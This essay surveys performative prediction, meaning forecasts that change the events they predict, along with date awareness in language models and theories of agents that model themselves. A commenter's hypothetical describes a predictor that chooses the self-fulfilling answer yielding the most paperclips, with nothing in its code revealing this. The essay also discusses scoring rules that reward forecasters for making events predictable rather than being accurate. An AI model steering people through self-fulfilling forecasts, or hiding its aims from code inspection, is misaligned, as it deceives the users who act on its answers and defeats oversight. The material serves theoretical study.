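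A model's choice of words can indicate its training cutoff fairly accurately, even when its answers about the date don't. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). They treated the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely as the model's implied current year. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, that year was on average within about ten months of the cutoff. When the researchers asked two of these models directly for the current year, the average answers were 2011 and 2016, although their training data ran to 2023. Both models answered 2023 only after further training on example conversations.

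### What changes when a model learns the date

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried every year from 1900 to 2250 there. One small model, which they had trained to expect a year in that position, named the right year 94.6% of the time. Its verb tenses implied the right year only 1.7% of the time, and the year they implied was always between 2019 and 2030. Some other models did better, but larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, shifted its tenses to the right year in 53% of cases, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in only about 1%, though both named the year correctly every time. A model can evidently repeat a date from its prompt and still choose its verbs as if the year were close to the end of its training data.

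False dates have a similarly superficial effect. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each event. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure from four options as its prediction.

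Other researchers have had some success with prompts that tell a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found both potential and limitations in this approach. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that asking the model to recall information before answering worked better than asking for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning.

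True dates can help a lot, depending on where the user puts them. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the correct answer to thousands of questions. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) found that at least 20 of 67 models had information about the reform. But when asked which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Beginning the question with "as of" and a recent month raised the figure to as much as 100%.

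The same information helped much less in the system prompt. In a follow-up on 80 addresses, with today's date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never did so. Those two results differ in both the reasoning and the date's position, but Phan and Nguyen also compared the positions directly, and most models did better with the date in the question. They ran each condition only once and chose this comparison after seeing their main results.

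These models had already read about the reform, so the date helped them choose between two facts they had. The agency question is harder, because M has read nothing about any successor and can only become less sure. In the nearest experiment, which Phan and Nguyen cite, Wallat and colleagues gave models both the date and their training cutoff and found mostly small gains. But a count of correct answers would miss much of the possible benefit. If M went on naming the same head of the agency but lowered its confidence from 95% to 64%, its log loss would fall by 0.66 bits a question, even though it got no more answers right. None of these studies scored a model's stated probabilities before and after someone told it its true cutoff.

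## When a forecast changes the event it is about

M's answer about the head of a government agency has no effect on who holds the post. Other forecasts do affect the event. Suppose the newspaper prints M's forecast every Friday of the chance that a certain petrol station will run out of fuel over the weekend. When nobody expects a shortage, the station runs out on 10% of weekends. A warning sends some readers out to fill their tanks, and more of them go if the printed figure is higher. Let f(p) be the chance of a shortage after M has announced the probability p, and suppose that

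f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Engineers trained M on records that end before the newspaper began printing the forecast, so M forecasts 10%. Printing this forecast raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%. After a year, engineers retrain M on the new records. M now forecasts 18%, and the chance rises to 24.4%. The year after that, M forecasts 24.4%, and the chance rises to 29.5%. Each retraining moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%, so it takes 17 retrainings to get within one percentage point.

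The forecast stops changing at 50%, because f(0.5) = 0.5. A forecast that is still correct after the world has reacted to it is called a fixed point. Given f, M could solve p = 0.1 + 0.8p and announce 50% on the first Friday.

### Accurate forecasts with bad scores

Whether 50% is a better forecast than 10% depends on the meaning of "better". Besides log loss, forecasters often use squared error, which counts a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0, subtracts the forecast and squares the result. If the true chance is q, the average squared error is

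q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and (q − p)² measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. A weather forecaster can reduce only the second term, but M can also reduce the first by making the event less uncertain.

| M announces | True chance | Squared error | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 | unlimited |
| 4% | 13.2% | 0.123 | 0.66 |
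| 10% | 18% | 0.154 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 | unlimited |

Only the 50% announcement is accurate, and it has the highest squared error of any M could make. Announcing 0% or 100% is wrong by ten points, but it makes the weekend's outcome much easier to predict. Log loss rules out those two extremes, because a single weekend that went the other way would make the loss infinite. The loss is lowest at about 4% and about 96%. These two announcements get the same score, even though the station runs out on 13% of weekends after the first and 87% after the second, which makes a big difference to drivers.

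So far, a fact has counted as helpful to M if it lowered M's log loss. That test fails when the forecast influences the event. If M learns about its influence and corrects its forecast from 10% to 50%, its loss rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, yet a driver deciding whether to fill up needs the correct figure. The theory of scoring forecasts mostly avoids this problem by assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit version of the assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

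### What retraining achieves

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine-learning researchers a general account of such cases. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the outcomes that follow from the first model's use, so retraining on those outcomes leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the outcomes it brings about is no higher than any other model's loss would be on the outcomes that other model would bring about. For M, the stable forecast is 50%, while under squared error the optimal ones are 0% and 100%. In general, neither property implies the other, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of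 the field, also stresses.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the world doesn't react too strongly to the predictions. For M, with squared error, the last condition means that raising the forecast by one point must move the true chance by less than one point. The slope of 0.8 satisfies this. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

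They also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the influence is weak. For M, their bound on the distance equals the slope. With a slope of 0.02, the two forecasts would be at most two percentage points apart, and the conflict between accuracy and score would hardly matter. With a slope of 0.8, the bound is 80 points, and the actual gap is 50.

Because stable models can be far from the optimum, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, developed methods for minimizing the loss directly. This approach makes sense for a bank that wants fewer defaults, but much less for a newspaper, whose readers would get a false number because it scores well.

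### Whether a better scoring rule would help

A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score whenever the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. Log loss and squared error are both proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked whether any proper rule would also reward honesty from a forecaster who knows f and can influence the outcome.

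Their first results are discouraging. Under fairly mild assumptions about how f varies, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. The reason lies in what happens when a forecaster moves slightly away from one. The error in the forecast starts at zero and grows with the square of the move, so a small move costs almost nothing. The same move usually changes the event's predictability in direct proportion to its size, so there is nearly always a direction in which the score improves. (M's 50% is a special case, because q(1 − q) is flat at its peak. Both effects then grow with the square of the move, but the gain in predictability is 16 times the cost in accuracy.)

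For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the true chance as desired, provided the slope of f has a known limit. These rules are hardly usable because the penalty for the same error has to vary enormously. A human forecaster might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. The researchers proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee.

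They also simulated events with five outcomes, using squared error and randomly chosen linear versions of f. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance between the lists of probabilities. The simulations are highly simplified, so they show that large errors are possible, but not how large the errors would be for a real newspaper.

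### Several fixed points, or none

Knowing f may not be enough to choose a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Here f has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these forecasts would be accurate if announced. Retraining leads to 10% from any starting point below 60% and to 90% from any point above it, so the bank's survival could depend on which forecast the newspaper happened to print first.

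Forecasts can also be self-defeating. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if nobody expects one, but warnings send drivers elsewhere, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of a jam f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecaster unaware of its influence announces 90%, and the chance drops to 18%. Retrained on that result, it announces 18%, and the chance jumps to 75.6%. With further retraining, the swings shrink and the forecast settles at 50%. A forecaster that knew f would announce 50% immediately, reducing its expected log loss from 2.75 bits to 1 and its expected squared error from 0.67 to 0.25. Here the accurate forecast also has the best expected score, but the two coincide exactly only because the fixed point is 50%.

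Perdomo and colleagues describe a case with no fixed point. The equivalent for the road is a jam that is certain if the forecast is below 50% and impossible if it is 50% or more. Retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 100% and 0%, each completely wrong. No forecast would be correct, but knowing f makes it possible to work out that announcing 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, compared with 1 for every forecast in the alternating series.

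Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a continuous f always has at least one fixed point, so f must jump to have none. Real drivers probably don't all change their minds at the same percentage, so a very steep f is more realistic than one that jumps. With a steep f, retraining might miss a fixed point that a forecaster could have calculated.

### What online training selects for

Maxwell doubted that a predictor would look for fixed points by default. He gave the example of a stock analyst who is about to write that a company will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realises that his column will make investors sell, so he searches for a column that would remain true after publication. Maxwell regarded this search as an extra function that ordinary prediction doesn't include. He also argued that a predictor can't take its own forecast as an input, because it hasn't made the forecast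 yet.

Finnveden thought that online learning could supply the extra function, because a model that happened to learn a way of finding fixed points would make predictions that came true. Maxwell, who was considering offline learning, accepted that a model trained on a record of its own past forecasts and their results might learn to make its forecasts more self-fulfilling.

Both of them left open which online method the trainers would use, and the choice matters. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analysed the usual procedure, in which gradient descent takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. If the petrol station runs out, M's forecast goes up a little, and if it doesn't, the forecast goes down. On average, the forecast rises when f(p) is above p and falls when f(p) is below p. If M announces 10%, the true chance is 18%, so its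 forecast tends to rise, and it keeps rising until it reaches 50%. Meanwhile, its expected squared error climbs from 0.154 to 0.25. The procedure is meant to reduce error, but it increases it here because it ignores the effect of the forecast on the outcome.

Other methods compare the scores that different forecasts actually received. One is the policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Starting from 10%, it would push M's forecast down to 0%, where the squared error is lower but the forecast is wrong.

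For probability forecasts, trial and error finds the announcement with the best score, while the ordinary gradient leads to accurate announcements. This seems to be the reverse of what Finnveden had expected, which was that an algorithm that tried things until something worked would end up searching for fixed points. Trainers could also introduce trial and error unintentionally. Treutlein and Hudson mention a search over learning algorithms that keeps whichever has the lowest accumulated loss, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds economic competition, since companies with better-scoring forecasters may drive out the others.

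Offline learning determines less about a model's behavior than Maxwell supposed. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes observe that historical data contain no case in which the model's answer changed the outcome. A model that would ignore its influence and one that would take it into account can therefore have the same training loss. The difference appears only when people start acting on the answers.

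### Reaching a fixed point without any self-knowledge

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Maxwell's post, described a predictor that converges to a fixed point even though it doesn't account for the effect of its forecasts. In each round it announces either A or B. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B the other 1%. If it announces B, B always happens. The predictor treats each round as an independent draw with a fixed chance of A, estimates that chance by Bayesian updating, and chooses its announcements at random in the estimated proportions. Kosoy claims that it will end up announcing B every time, provided it didn't rule out any range of values for that chance at the start.

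Her proof sketch supposes that the predictor settles on announcing B in some fraction b of rounds, with b below 1. B would then happen in all of those rounds and in 1% of the rest, which makes

b + 0.01(1 − b)

and this is more than b. The predictor learns from what happens, so it would have to raise its share of B announcements to match, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. Only b = 1 avoids the contradiction. This is the petrol station again with different numbers, since the expression equals 0.01 + 0.99b and has its fixed point at 1.

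The sketch gives no rate for the decline in A's share, which happens very slowly. The predictor weights all past rounds equally, so each new round counts for less. A's share shrinks roughly as n^(−0.01), where n is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds. If an announcement of A came true only half the time, halving the share would take four times as many rounds. The decline would also be faster if engineers discarded old data at each retraining, with each halving taking about 69 retrainings in Kosoy's original version.

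Demski added that a predictor might foresee a drift like this and skip to its end point. He imagined someone who often asks the predictor what they will do next and tends to do whatever it answers. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the regularities, and they settle into a pattern that neither was searching for. A predictor that anticipated part of this process would complete that part in its own calculations.

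A commenter called Bunthut challenged Maxwell's claim that a predictor can't know its forecast in advance. Bunthut described a machine with a crude model of "the metal box on your desk", which is the machine itself. According to the model, the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Suppose someone asks the machine how likely her digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how carefully she protects them, which depends on the answer she gets. The machine works out which answers would be self-fulfilling. Its model predicts that the box will give the lowest of these, because a worried owner will print everything out and need paperclips. Giving that answer will make it true, so the machine gives it.

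The machine never simulates itself in detail, so there is no infinite regress. It also doesn't have to recognise that it is the box. Its model of the box could start as pure invention and still pass every check because, in Bunthut's words, "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple". An engineer reading the source code would find nothing about paperclips. The example works only if there are several possible fixed points. If there were only one, as in the petrol station example, the paperclips would make no difference to the answer.

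Maxwell awarded Bunthut the prize. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, he argued that a predictor can make self-fulfilling prophecies if it merely believes that some forecaster is reliable. He imagined two machines, A and B. A has learned that B's forecasts always come true, and is predicting what will happen after an important person consults B. A drafts a story of the future and revises whatever seems implausible. A story in which B's forecast fails is implausible, so A changes the forecast to match the events. But the important person acts on the forecast, so the events have to change as well. A keeps revising until the forecast and the events agree, which is a fixed point. A may reach it without containing any information about itself.

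When a commenter asked Maxwell to explain this, he conceded that it wouldn't always happen. Fixing either the forecast or the events might make the other worse, leaving A stuck with a story that no single change would improve. He still thought a good search method would tend to reach a fixed point, since a story with a correct forecast is among the most plausible available.

Asking M again can have the same effect. If M has its forecast from last Friday and information about how drivers will respond, its next answer takes both into account, and a newspaper that kept asking would get 10%, 18%, 24.4% and so on within an afternoon. The same thing can happen when two predictors receive each other's forecasts. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own system about semiconductor prices. Each system predicts as if nobody will see its own answer but people will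 see the other's. A pair of answers that neither system would revise is a fixed point.

As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking for a forecast on the condition that everyone ignores it and other very good predictors. M would then answer 10%, which is correct for a weekend without a warning. *Joint Scoring Rules* makes the related point that a forecast conditional on people's reaction is no longer self-fulfilling, because the forecast affects the event only through that reaction.

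### Where the useful knowledge comes from

To announce 50% on the first Friday, M needs f, which is a fact about drivers. M's source code determines how it turns data into a percentage, but contains nothing about how many people read the newspaper or how much fuel the station keeps in its tanks. If engineers replaced M with a different system that announced the same figures, the drivers would behave the same way. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) likewise models outcomes as depending on a network's predictions and not on its weights.

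M could learn f from a record of announcements and outcomes. Suppose the station ran out on 18% of the weekends that followed an announcement of 10%, and on 50% of those that followed an announcement of 50%. If f is a straight line, its slope is (0.50 − 0.18) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 0.8, and its intercept is 0.1. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) describes a method from Miller and colleagues that first learns how outcomes respond to the model, then uses the result to reduce the loss. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the earlier step of detecting, from a stream of data, that predictions are having an effect at all.

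The record can show how announcements affect shortages only if the announcements varied for reasons unrelated to demand. If M had always announced 10%, a shortage rate of 18% could just as well mean that the station had become busier. If M gave its high figures before holiday weekends, when the station would have run out anyway, the announcements could wrongly appear to have caused the shortages. The newspaper could avoid both problems by occasionally changing the printed figure at random, though it would be printing some figures it didn't believe.

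M also needs some self-location to use f immediately. Suppose it has information about how drivers respond to the newspaper's forecast, but not that its own answer is about to become that forecast. If its calculation assumes the newspaper will print 10% as usual, it will answer 18%. The newspaper prints 18%, the chance becomes 24.4%, and M's forecast is one step behind, as it was with retraining. Adding one sentence to the prompt, to tell M that its answer will appear in Friday's paper, could make the 17 retrainings unnecessary. An engineer who had studied only M's architecture couldn't have written that sentence, because it is about how people use M.

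Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on simulated loan applicants with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues involved no trained model. A similar trial with a language model would be easy to run. Researchers could give the model a table of past announcements and shortage rates, ask for a probability, and tell it either that the newspaper will print its answer or that nobody will see it. A model that accounted for its causal role would answer 50% in the first case and 10% in the second. Adding a description of its architecture to the prompt should change neither answer.

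## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

M needed facts about drivers to forecast fuel shortages, and didn't need any about its own code. The code looks more useful when M is part of what it has to predict. M could tell a reader on Monday which restaurant it will recommend in Friday's column if it had its code and weights, Friday's prompt, the random settings and enough computing time, but anyone else with the same files and computing time could do so too.

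Self-simulation fails when the answer depends on the simulation. Suppose the reader asks M how many words its reply will contain. M starts to simulate itself replying. The simulated M has to answer the same question, so it starts its own simulation, and so on. Each simulation needs the result of the one inside it, so none of them ever finishes, however fast the computer is.

M could end the regress by limiting its depth. If simulating one step of a program takes ten steps, a million steps are enough to run the first simulation for 100,000 steps, the one inside it for 10,000, and the sixth for only one. The innermost M has to guess, and the predictions at every layer above depend on that guess.

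Two programs that try to predict each other can produce the same regress. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other's code to find out what it will choose, neither finishes.

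A cleverer method than simulation wouldn't let both players predict each other. If the first player is going to choose heads and the second can predict this, the second will choose tails. But if the first can predict that, it will choose tails as well, which contradicts the assumption that it would choose heads. The same reasoning rules out tails. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Binmore, who wrote that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly from their design, but not while also taking part in the game.

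### What a program can do with its own text

It may seem that no program could contain its own complete text, because the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a basic result about computation, shows that this isn't an obstacle. For any job that a program can do on a text, some program does that job on its own text. The trick works in English too:

> Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

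Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted words will write out the whole line again, including the quotation. The line uses the same words twice, once as an instruction and once as the text the instruction applies to, so it doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself. A program can reproduce its own code in the same way.

A program that has its own text can quickly compute its length or check whether it contains a certain routine. If the program is simple enough, it can even work out its own output from the text without running that text. For example, a program whose only command is "print Thai" is easy to predict. But no method can predict the output of every program from its text.

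The proof uses a hypothetical program called Forecaster, which reads the text of any other program and predicts whether that program will print "yes" or "no". A programmer then writes a second program, Contrary, which obtains its own text by Kleene's method, runs Forecaster on it and prints the opposite of the prediction. Any prediction Forecaster makes about Contrary is therefore wrong, and if it never makes one, it has also failed. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and it applies however Forecaster works and however much computing time it has.

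The argument also rules out a method of prediction that is always right and always faster than running the program. Such a method would have to be right about Contrary too. Contrary runs Forecaster as one of its steps, so Forecaster announces its prediction before Contrary prints anything, but the prediction is wrong.

Giving probabilities doesn't get round this. Suppose Contrary prints "no" if Forecaster puts "yes" above 50%, and "yes" otherwise. Forecaster then never gives more than 50% to what actually happens, and its log loss is at least 1 bit. It could do no better than to answer 50% every time, which is what a forecaster with no information would do. (This is the traffic jam with no fixed point again, with a program in place of the drivers.)

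Someone whom Contrary doesn't consult can predict it correctly every time by running Forecaster on Contrary's text and reversing the announcement. Similarly, if a reader tells M to forecast its own recommendation and then recommend the other restaurant, M can't print a correct forecast, but an editor with M's files can write one and keep it hidden from M in a sealed envelope. This is the opposite of privileged access, since the outsider can know something that the system can't correctly announce. It happens only when the forecast affects what it predicts, though, and M's Friday column doesn't normally depend on what M told a reader on Monday.

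### A learner that misses its own constraint

The diagonal argument applies to systems that must be right about every program, including themselves. Most learning systems need to do much less, and Daniel Dewey thought self-modelling was no great problem for them. In *World-models containing self-models*, he suggested that an ordinary computable agent could learn about itself along with the rest of the world. He began with a case in which a common design fails to do this.

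The system learns a task by repeating it. Its model predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action. To choose an action, the system searches possible sequences of actions for the one with the highest predicted total reward. In Dewey's case, one action gives a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the attempt.

Suppose that each attempt lasts ten steps and that the situation includes the number of steps left. A safe action earns 1 point. Another action, grabbing, earns 5 points, but afterward the system can only do nothing, which earns 0. From experience, the model correctly learns what grabbing and doing nothing earn. It never learns that grabbing leads to doing nothing, because it takes the system's actions as inputs and never predicts them. The search therefore treats every sequence of actions as available. The sequence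 with the highest predicted score is ten grabs, for 50 points, so the system grabs at once and ends up with 5. More attempts don't correct the error, because the system can never try a second grab in the same attempt and see it fail.

Dewey's remedy was a second model that predicts the next situation from the current one alone. Because the action is no longer an input, this model has to learn what the system tends to do. After a grab, it predicts that nothing will happen for the next nine steps. The system can test each action with the first model and use the second to predict everything that follows.

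Grabbing immediately is now worth 5 points. The safe action is worth 1 point plus whatever the system earns next. All the system's earlier attempts began with a grab, so the second model presumably predicts a grab at the next opportunity, which brings the safe action's total to 6. The system therefore takes the safe action. It does the same at every step until the last, when it grabs and finishes with 14 points, the task's maximum.

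The system learned this useful fact about itself from a record of its own behaviour, without reading any code. An engineer could have saved it some bad attempts by telling it that grabbing disables its other actions. But the original planner couldn't have used that information, because it had no way to take predictions about its own choices into account.

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, replied that Dewey's second model more or less ignores the agent. It predicts the next situation by averaging over what the agent has done before. If a line in the source code will make the agent behave differently in a new situation, the model cannot predict the change until that line has run. Taylor wanted an integrated model that could reason from the code to the behaviour whenever that helped a prediction.

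Dewey confirmed that he meant a model of the world that contains a model of the agent, whether rough or exact. He thought that, given enough evidence, a system with limited resources should be able to arrive at any computable hypothesis, including one about itself.

### A billion steps to predict in a thousand

Taylor answered by considering an agent that runs every hypothesis of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps. There are about 2^*l* hypotheses, so the agent needs about 2^*l* × *t* steps. But a hypothesis about the agent has only *t* steps to predict the result of that computation.

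With *l* = 20 and *t* = 1,000, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, hypotheses of the full length, and running each for 1,000 steps takes just over a billion steps in total. (Including shorter hypotheses would roughly double this.) A hypothesis that describes this agent therefore has a thousand steps to predict the outcome of the agent's billion. If each hypothesis gets a million steps instead, the agent needs about a trillion, so the ratio is still about a million to one, and each extra bit of hypothesis length doubles that ratio.

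So no hypothesis can contain a step-by-step simulation of the agent, but a hypothesis can still predict a lot about it. A thousand steps are more than enough to look up and apply a fact such as "this agent counts letters correctly 40% of the time". Similarly, someone can predict that a chess program will beat her without being able to work out any of its moves. Dewey made the related point that an agent modelling itself only has to predict something as clever as itself, not something cleverer.

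Taylor thought the missing piece was a theory of how a small computation can reason well about a large one. Researchers call part of this problem logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a system could deduce if it had the time. A system with its own source code is uncertain in this way about most of its own behaviour. Dewey came to see self-modelling as mainly an application of the wider problem, and Taylor agreed. She allowed that a system might manage it in practice before anyone understood why.

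### Why Solomonoff induction leaves itself out

Taylor also used Solomonoff induction to argue against Dewey. She asked why we should expect a limited predictor to do better if an ideal one with unlimited computing power has no hypothesis about itself.

Solomonoff induction gives each program of *n* bits a starting weight of 2^(−*n*) and drops it as soon as its output disagrees with the data. If a program of N bits is producing the data, the method assigns the stream a probability of at least 2^(−N), so its total log loss is at most N bits, however long the stream. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) express this in terms of mistakes, saying that after fewer than N wrong predictions, the method predicts everything that follows perfectly.

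No computer program can provide that guarantee. Suppose a program could carry out the method. A programmer could then write a Contrary for it, which runs the method at every step and prints whichever digit the method gives the lower probability. The method would lose at least 1 bit on each digit. If this Contrary is N bits long, the total loss after N + 1 digits would exceed the method's guaranteed maximum of N bits for a program of that length. So no program can carry out the method exactly. If all of the method's hypotheses are ordinary programs that produce predictions, the method isn't one of them.

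Taylor's claim is too general, because the exclusion depends on the choice of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version with a wider class of hypotheses. This class includes any set of probabilities that is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach it from below through better and better estimates, even if nobody can tell how close the estimates are. Solomonoff's mixture belongs to this class, so in this version the predictor is among its own hypotheses.

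The problem returns when the predictor has to act. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, predicts its surroundings by Solomonoff induction and then searches all possible plans for the best one. To choose between two plans, an agent must determine which has the higher value. Estimates that only rise toward the true value can't settle this, because the plan with the lower estimate may still overtake the other. AIXI's choices fall outside the wider class, and so does any world that contains another AIXI.

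This matters because such a predictor's forecasts are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities if it gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero, but may never do so otherwise. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work in general. Meulemans and colleagues describe two agents, each with a list of strategies the other might be using. If the second agent's real strategy isn't on the first agent's list, somebody can add it. But that changes the first agent's beliefs and therefore its best strategy, which may be missing from the second agent's list. Adding that one changes the second agent's strategy in turn. Somebody has to find lists that already include the strategies the agents will choose given those lists.

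Computable versions of Solomonoff induction exist, but Taylor's arithmetic applies to them too. Grau-Moya and colleagues defined one that limits the length of the programs and the number of steps each may run, as Taylor's agent does. They sampled programs of this kind and trained neural networks on the output. Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. A network trained this way doesn't run a million programs for each prediction, so the million-to-one ratio doesn't apply to it directly. But it still can't contain a full-size simulation of itself and have room for anything else.

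### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Computer scientists often study uncomputable things by imagining an oracle, a device that correctly answers a program's questions by unexplained means. The best-known oracle determines whether a given program will ever stop. It doesn't solve the problem in Matching Pennies, because it answers only for ordinary programs, not for players that consult the oracle.

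The oracle of Fallenstein and colleagues answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program prints 1 with probability greater than a given number *p*. The oracle always answers correctly unless the true probability equals *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

That last clause resolves the problem with Contrary. Suppose Contrary queries the oracle on whether Contrary will print 1 with probability greater than one-half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability *x*, Contrary prints 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were below one-half, Contrary would print 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to say yes every time and *x* would be 1. If *x* were above one-half, the oracle would have to say no every time and *x* would be 0. The only consistent value is *x* = ½, where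 Contrary prints 1 half the time and the oracle gives no false answers.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle of this kind exists for all such programs. They also proved that agents who use it to choose their best actions will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. Nobody has to tell the agents which parts of the world are players, because an opponent is another program that the oracle can answer questions about.

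The oracle removes the contradiction but doesn't improve predictions of anything that can defy a forecast. The correct forecast for Contrary is 50%, which gives a loss of 1 bit each time, the same as Forecaster's. Similarly, the players in Matching Pennies know each other's exact probabilities but still can't predict the outcome.

No real machine can contain such an oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one is limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to its answers. But nobody can tell from the guesses when they have come close enough, and no program can compute the oracle outright. Taylor pointed to a further gap in her exchange with Dewey. An agent with the oracle can look up the choices of a far cleverer agent for nothing, and she saw no obvious counterpart for agents with limited resources.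 (Another participant proposed one, called optimal predictors, but added that both were tools for analysis and not algorithms.)

A game can have several Nash equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that each corresponds to some reflective oracle. Players who consult the same oracle therefore start with forecasts of each other that agree. Two real systems have no such oracle to consult and would have to reach agreement some other way, such as by watching each other for a long time.

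### Learning to predict one's own next move

AIXI plans its whole future without predicting its own actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter briefly mentions the alternative of treating an agent's own actions as random quantities to be predicted like anything else. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) presents Self-AIXI, an ideal agent built around self-prediction.

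Self-AIXI holds two sets of hypotheses, one about its surroundings and one about which strategy it is following. It updates the probabilities of the strategies by observing its own actions, much as an outsider with a complete log would, and doesn't read its own source code. It chooses an action by calculating the value of each possible action, assuming it will afterwards behave as its strategy hypotheses predict, and taking the one with the highest value.

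Dewey's repaired learner did the same thing on a small scale. Its self-model predicted an early grab, and by looking one step ahead the learner found a slightly better action. That choice then becomes part of the record, and the self-model learns to predict it. The next choice improves on a self-model that already includes the last improvement, so the learner gradually takes more distant consequences into account, even though it only ever plans one step ahead.

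Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. They also compared rough, computable versions of the two agents in five simple environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two. This modestly supports the idea that an agent can replace some of its planning by learning to predict its own actions.

The theorem assumes that Self-AIXI's own strategy is among the strategies it considers, which is the grain of truth condition again. Catt and colleagues suggest that adding the missing strategy to the list might be enough, as one can add a mixture of environments to its own list. But averaging a mixture with itself leaves it unchanged, whereas adding the agent's strategy changes the self-model, and with it the strategy. The theorem also assumes that the agent's errors aren't too much worse after actions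 it wouldn't normally take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases.

Later work has repaired part of this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that Catt and colleagues never constructed a set of strategies that includes the agent's own, and uses reflective oracles to supply one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also calls the original assumptions unjustified. It proposes a Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random, and proves that this version eventually comes close to the best possible performance. Random actions are also useful in practice, because an agent that always does what it expects to do collects no data on the alternatives.

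### Two copies in one game

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its surroundings, updating the first only on its actions and the second only on its observations. This is a mistake if the surroundings contain something similar to the agent. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a single set of hypotheses, each describing a whole universe that includes the agent. When such an agent acts, it learns a little about which universe it is in, and so about any similar agents there.

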